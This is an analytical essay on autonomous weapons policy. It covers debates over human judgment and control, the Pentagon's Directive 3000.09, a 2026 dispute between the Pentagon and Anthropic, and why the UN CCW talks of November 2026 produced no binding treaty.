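Roff and Moyes require human judgment about each attack, but not human approval of every shot. The judgment must come from someone at the tactical level, close to the fighting. Orders from higher up are not enough, and a weapon may not begin another attack unless a person orders it to. They admit that the law does not define exactly where one attack ends, and that a single attack can involve several targets. They fear that armed forces will interpret "attack" so broadly that one approval covers almost anything.

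By this standard, the Phalanx probably passes, since its crew are present and can intervene. The missile might pass if the operator knows enough about what is in the area, but nobody can overrule it, which counts against it. The drone fails unless all the bombers it meets belong to one attack, because only the commander who approved the mission exercised judgment. Whether the tank passes would depend on how its crew or controllers supervised it.

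Horowitz explains that the US government has consistently opposed the phrase because many existing weapons would not meet the standard, which is much the same reason Scharre gave in 2014. The objection is good if control means being able to stop a weapon until the moment of impact. It is weaker against Roff and Moyes, who accept intervention by another system or process and say that "timely" intervention could mean anything from picoseconds to days. A gunner who knows what is at the aim point arguably has enough control over an ordinary shell. But a government that agreed to the phrase could not be sure which interpretation would prevail.

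The disagreement is partly about substance. Human Rights Watch noticed that the 2023 revision of the directive had removed several references to "control". An official explained that the word had raised questions about how it differed from "judgment". Human Rights Watch prefers "control" because it covers both the mental decision and the physical act of preventing harm. Someone who launches Horowitz's missile has exercised judgment but no longer controls the missile. Britain's defense ministry uses both ideas, speaking of "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education website.

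### Judging targets that nobody has seen

Roff and Moyes base their case on Article 57 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions to spare civilians. They infer that people must take these precautions for each attack separately. The United States has not ratified the protocol, and the wording leaves open whether a human must approve each attack, since a commander who approves a mission could be among those who plan an attack.

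Commanders have long approved attacks on targets they could not see, for instance by shelling a wood that probably hides enemy troops. Approving the drone's mission also takes real judgment, but the commander is judging a rule, such as "attack any enemy bomber in this area during the next hour". The rule is a good substitute for judging each target if nearly everything that fits it is a lawful target and will remain one. Enemy bombers over the open sea come close to meeting that condition, but infantry do not, because the law protects soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, and nobody can know hours beforehand who they will be. Better software might recognize a surrender, but it would then be making a judgment no person had made. This is a legal reason to accept Horowitz's rule about clean battlefields, in addition to his technical one.

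Just Security describes a harder case. A brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of tanks that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. Because the commander selected a specific group, the drones are apparently semi-autonomous and need no senior review. Yet they would have to work out which tanks in the area had belonged to that group. Even if the commander's judgment was sound at launch, it may be out of date by the time the drones attack.

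The directive partly addresses this by requiring a weapon to stop or ask an operator for further input if it cannot finish its attack within the limits its commander intended. If the enemy has jammed the link, the weapon can only stop. This works well if the commander set tight limits, but the directive doesn't specify how tight they should be or how recent the commander's information must be.

Human Rights Watch would go further and prohibit weapons that target people or work without meaningful human control. It objects to a new line in the directive's glossary, under which minimizing failures "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". It thinks never engaging may be right when a weapon targets people or lacks meaningful human control. The Pentagon's position is more reasonable for a missile aimed at bombers than for a drone that targets infantry,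 and the directive allows both.

### Would approval for each attack help?

Putting a person back in the loop would not necessarily improve judgment. Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in April 2026 that supervision turns into rubber-stamping when people are short of time and trust the machine too much. In 2003, US Patriot air-defense units in Iraq shot down two friendly aircraft. The first was a British Tornado, and the operator had less than ten seconds to decide. The Army then kept launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate human step, but an officer ordered launchers to "ready" as a precaution, which automatically set off the second attack. Both mistakes happened even though there was hardly any civilian traffic in that airspace.

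The group wants Congress to guarantee at least five seconds for a human decision before a lethal autonomous attack. Commanders could obtain waivers, and urgent defensive systems would be exempt. The group's own evidence suggests that this would achieve little, because it says operators cannot properly process and override a recommendation in ten seconds or less. The five-second figure is based partly on a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. The exemption would probably cover the Patriot, the source of the group's best examples. The rule would do more to restrict Horowitz's missile and drone, since nobody could use the five seconds without a working communications link. The group recognizes that lost communications are both the strongest reason for autonomy and the situation in which mistakes are most dangerous.

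In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, Holland Michel (2026) is more concerned with the user's state of mind. Holland Michel finds the term "meaningful" control too vague, because some people take it to require a finger on the trigger and others think an engineer can provide it by writing the targeting code. In Holland Michel's view, neither following a checklist nor having a kill switch that nobody will ever use amounts to control. Holland Michel instead proposes "mindful" control, which requires an attentive, undistracted user. For example, a weapon's interface could require the user to confirm from another source that no civilians are near the target.

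Attentiveness would be difficult to write into a treaty, and it is hard to apply to a ship under missile attack if, as claimed, nobody can rush a mindful act. It is more useful as a standard for investigators, who could ask whether a commander had thought about the particular mission or had simply trusted the software. Horowitz responds to the critics that some person is always responsible for the use of force. That may be true, but a commander can be responsible for a mission without having thought much about it.

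### American policy in late 2026

Early in 2026, the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out over limits on the military's use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons, but he did not rule them out forever. The company sued the administration in March. Horowitz's essay explains why the Pentagon objected to the condition on weapons. The directive does not require a human in the loop, so Anthropic was asking for a new limit.

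On 5 June, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. It requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products, which many people saw as a response to the Anthropic dispute, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. It also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews of it. A week later, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and Marine veteran, warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon seems not to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is apparently still in force.

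Meanwhile, the Pentagon is preparing to use more of these weapons. Hegseth has proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo set deadlines for organizing it, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). In October, Congress's watchdog reported that the Pentagon's AI projects, some of which are weapons, do not always closely follow its own AI guidelines, according to Eisner's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

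Congress may impose stricter rules. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defense bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the senior reviews into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would also require human supervision and a way to intervene in or stop a weapon's operation. The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. The Senate committee supports lethal autonomous weapons and wants the military to "maximize uses" of the technology, but its draft, read strictly, would rule out Horowitz's missile, because nobody can intervene once it has left the aircraft.

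## Why have the UN talks produced no treaty?

Most governments now say they want a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. There is still no treaty because the CCW decides by consensus and a few states, above all Russia and the United States, do not want one. People disagree about whether those states have good reasons.

### From informal meetings to a list of elements

CCW states held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016 and then set up the Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group began work in 2017. In 2019 the states agreed that humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons and force, as Work (2021) recalls.

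An attempt to open treaty negotiations failed in December 2021. Russia had refused to allow any formal session that was not fully in person (Acheson, 2021, *The imperative of preventing autonomous violence*), so the consultations of 28 June to 2 July were informal and online. The group of experts held formal meetings later in the year. At the September and October meeting, most states called for a new binding instrument, while a minority including the United States, Russia and India considered existing law sufficient, according to Human Rights Watch (2021). The experts could not agree on a report, and the December review conference only extended the talks.

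In 2023 the states gave the group three years to produce "a set of elements of an instrument" (mandate quoted in Varella, 2024, *The Minority Wins Again at the CCW*). The phrase left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. The debate was also spreading beyond Geneva. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI describes three parallel tracks since 2023: the CCW group, the REAIM summits on military AI, and the UN General Assembly.

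The General Assembly can adopt resolutions by majority. In December 2024, 166 states voted for resolution 79/62, which arranged consultations in New York for all UN members. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it, and 15 states abstained. On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee called on CCW members to move to negotiations, by 163 votes to 5 with 9 abstentions. The United States and Israel joined the three earlier opponents, and China abstained. These votes show that few governments openly oppose a treaty, but the Assembly cannot oblige the CCW to negotiate one.

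### How one state can stop a treaty

In the CCW, a proposal passes only if no member state objects. One state can block a whole mandate by refusing a single word, even without allies or a better argument. Supporters of a proposal therefore tend to weaken it in advance to suit the most reluctant state.

CCW protocols bind only the states that join them. The protocol on blinding lasers, for example, had 111 parties in May 2026, out of 128 CCW members. States that dislike a new protocol probably block it, rather than just staying out, because a treaty can cause trouble for outsiders too. Allies that had joined might refuse to take part in operations with prohibited weapons, and campaigners hope that a treaty would make the weapons disreputable everywhere.

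### The conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended early on 21 November, a few hours late. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year. Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave the campaign's own count. The conference held no vote that could confirm the number, but the ICRC also spoke of an overwhelming majority in favor of negotiations.

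The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) compared the main proposals with the final document that the UN published as adopted:

| | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft to the 2027 meeting of CCW states | 25 days in 2027 |
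| Proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft to the 2028 meeting | 15 days a year |
| Decision adopted | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report to the 2028 meeting | 10 days a year |

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording weakened. Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. A clear majority had backed negotiating a protocol by 2028, but by Thursday evening all the operative parts were in square brackets because states had not agreed on them. On Friday the proposal changed from a "framework protocol" to a protocol, and then to an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning the text read that states would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected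 to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, confirmed part of this account. He said some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate", but he did not name them (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026).

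Under the decision, the experts will draft an instrument that sets out which principles and requirements of humanitarian law apply to these weapons and how states should implement them. They will also consider whether the law needs codifying or developing. They meet next on 1–5 March 2027 and must report to the CCW states in 2028, recommending what legal form the instrument should take, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. The experts, like the CCW states, decide by consensus, so a single state could block the recommendation or, later, the protocol itself.

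Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but accepted that people could view it optimistically or pessimistically, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The experts have made some progress by moving from listing elements to writing the instrument itself, but they may still spend two years writing a voluntary guide.

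### Disagreement or obstruction?

People close to the armed forces tend to say that the talks have stalled because states do not agree on what they would be banning. In Breaking Defense's *‘Not the right time’* (2023), a State Department spokesman said that states had "basic disagreements" about which weapons they were discussing and what the problem was, and that negotiations on that basis were likely to fail.

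In 2023, it was fair to object that two governments could support "a ban" and mean very different weapons. China had proposed a definition that covered little more than indiscriminate lethal machines that nobody supervises or can switch off. The usual definition, by contrast, includes mundane systems that have existed for decades, as *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out in the Texas National Security Review, a journal linked to War on the Rocks.

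The lack of an agreed definition is a weaker explanation now. In September 2026 the experts agreed on the elements of a definition, yet two months later the United States still wanted a non-binding document and Russia still would not negotiate. States remain divided over the rules themselves. The ICRC complained that the experts had failed to agree on prohibitions or restrictions and had only confirmed general principles of humanitarian law. The seven states that wanted a quick protocol answered that states should settle such points in negotiations.

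The difficulty of verification does not explain the deadlock either, though it is a good reason to doubt that a ban would work. States could have negotiated over inspections too, and the CCW's existing protocols have no inspection system.

The belief that existing law is enough explains the lack of a treaty better than disagreement over definitions does. In a paper of 4 November, the United States argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits on these weapons, and that autonomy, properly used, could reduce the danger to civilians. It also said that states could update a non-binding document more easily as technology changed, and apply it without waiting for ratification. A government that holds this view will oppose a binding treaty even if others define the weapons clearly.

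Campaigners blame a few military powers. Human Rights Watch (2022) wrote that these powers had repeatedly used the consensus rule to block proposals with majority support. The best evidence comes from disputes over procedure. Russia refused to meet online in 2021, for reasons unrelated to definitions, and held up the agenda on the first day of the November 2026 conference. The states never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure.

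The evidence against the United States is less specific. Løvold accuses both the United States and Russia of weakening the text, but attributes the last objections only to Russia. The final talks were held in private, and the final document does not name the objectors. Not all military powers oppose a treaty. Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons, told the conference that its decision on the subject would make or break the convention's credibility.

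Neither explanation fully accounts for the majority's behavior, since supporters of a treaty could have negotiated one outside the CCW years ago. Human Rights Watch recommended this in 2022, noting that states had negotiated the treaties on mines and cluster munitions in independent conferences. Some governments probably hesitate because they want the major powers to take part. Japan told the UN in 2024 that it did not intend to develop lethal weapons that operate with no human involvement, but it preferred "effective rules" to legally binding ones and wanted states with advanced technology to participate. A treaty without China, North Korea and Russia would do little about the weapons that worry Japan most.

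### Who has to prove what?

Mary Wareham, an arms expert at Human Rights Watch, says autonomous weapons "will invariably violate" humanitarian and human rights law (Human Rights Watch, 2025). On this view, governments should act before the harm occurs. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* puts the burden of proof on critics and tells them to find "actual problems" instead of "phantom concerns".

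"Invariably" is too strong, because a ship's gun that shoots down a missile over the open sea breaks neither body of law. But outsiders can hardly prove that a weapon is dangerous if armies keep their test results secret. The Pentagon's directive is more sensible because it makes developers show that a weapon works before the armed forces field it. The remaining disagreement is over who should judge the proof. The American government trusts its own officials, whereas campaigners want rules that other countries can invoke against it.

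### One attack or one order?

Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy armored vehicles in a ten-kilometer square over the next six hours, and it strikes twelve times. Someone who judges each attack separately, as Article 36 does, will ask whether a person controlled each strike, while someone who judges the order will ask whether the commander had good grounds for sending the drone on those terms.

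Horowitz takes the second view, and distinguishes control over the use of force from control over an individual weapon. *Autonomous control is human control*, a 2018 guest post on the Red Cross (ICRC) law blog, reaches a similar conclusion using the campaigners' own term, "meaningful human control". It defines the term as whatever human or technical measures ensure that an operation follows the commander's intent and the law, and says this might not require a person in or on the loop.

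The gap narrows as the order becomes more restrictive. If the commander allowed one strike on one road in the next ten minutes, both sides would ask almost the same question. The elements that states approved in 2026 move partly in this direction. They call for a responsible human chain of command, suitable limits on an operation's scale, duration, area and types of target, and a way to deactivate the weapon where feasible. They don't quantify these limits, so the six-hour order might still be acceptable.

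### Are voluntary rules a step toward a treaty?

In February 2023 the United States presented a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the first REAIM summit, in The Hague. Horowitz wrote it while at the Pentagon, according to Penn Global's *Rules of Engagement*. It covers all military AI, including software that helps people find targets, and calls for testing, human oversight, clearly defined missions and a way to shut systems down. At first no other country publicly signed it. The United States revised it later that year, and CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) notes that the revision dropped the original's language on nuclear weapons. By November 2024, 58 countries had endorsed the declaration, but Russia and China had not.

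In his War on the Rocks essay, Horowitz says little about diplomacy and does not discuss the Geneva talks. He recommends the declaration, along with the Pentagon's directive, as a model for countries writing their own policies. Lauren Kahn, then at the Council on Foreign Relations, told Breaking Defense that the world needed "building blocks" and "baby steps" for the military AI already in use.

Stop Killer Robots called the declaration "feeble" and a step backwards. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association praised its principles but warned that a state could endorse them and then violate them "with impunity". The association titled its press release *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023).

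In 2023, American officials presented voluntary rules as an intermediate step. They said it was "not the right time" to negotiate a treaty and urged its supporters to accept a proposal by the United States and five allies that explained how existing law applied. The claim that this was an intermediate step became harder to believe in November 2026, when Washington argued that a non-binding document was the best outcome, not a step toward something stronger. The American commitment to voluntary rules has also weakened. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that about a third of the countries at a military AI summit in February endorsed a joint declaration, but the United States and China did not.

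The declaration may still have been useful, since it applies to software that a treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover. But there is little sign that it has brought its main sponsor closer to a treaty.

### The Red Cross's middle course

Some people combine parts of both positions. In *Taming Killer Robots*, a legal paper published by the US Air Force's university press, Cook finds autonomous weapons lawful but recommends requiring meaningful human control. Horowitz mentions a senior Air Force official who also used the campaigners' phrase "meaningful human control", contrary to American policy. In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer now argues for a duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, instead of a ban on a category of weapons. This duty would not require a perfect definition of autonomous weapons, but states would have to agree on what control means.

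The ICRC's proposal also falls between a total ban and no new law. It would prohibit autonomous weapons whose behavior users cannot predict and those that target people. It would limit the targets, duration, area and scale of other autonomous weapons, keep them away from civilians, and require human supervision. The ICRC argues that clear rules would also help developers by sparing them costly redesigns and reducing their legal risks.

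Human Rights Watch's outline for a treaty is similar, but it starts from a general duty to maintain meaningful human control and would prohibit weapons that lack it. Campaigners could accept most of the Red Cross's plan, although it would allow weapons that attack tanks and kill the crews inside.

The ban on unpredictable weapons should be the easiest part for armed forces to accept, because commanders have little use for a weapon whose behavior they can't predict. Yet it was dropped from the experts' final text despite wide support. The limits on time and area resemble what designers must already do under the directive. Armed forces would give up more by limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, because this would protect a civilian truck carrying ammunition, which the law now allows them to attack.

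The United States is least likely to accept the ban on targeting people. Horowitz himself doubts that present software could reliably tell combatants from civilians, so the ban would probably take little away from American forces today. But it would also stop them from using better software later, an option the directive deliberately keeps open.
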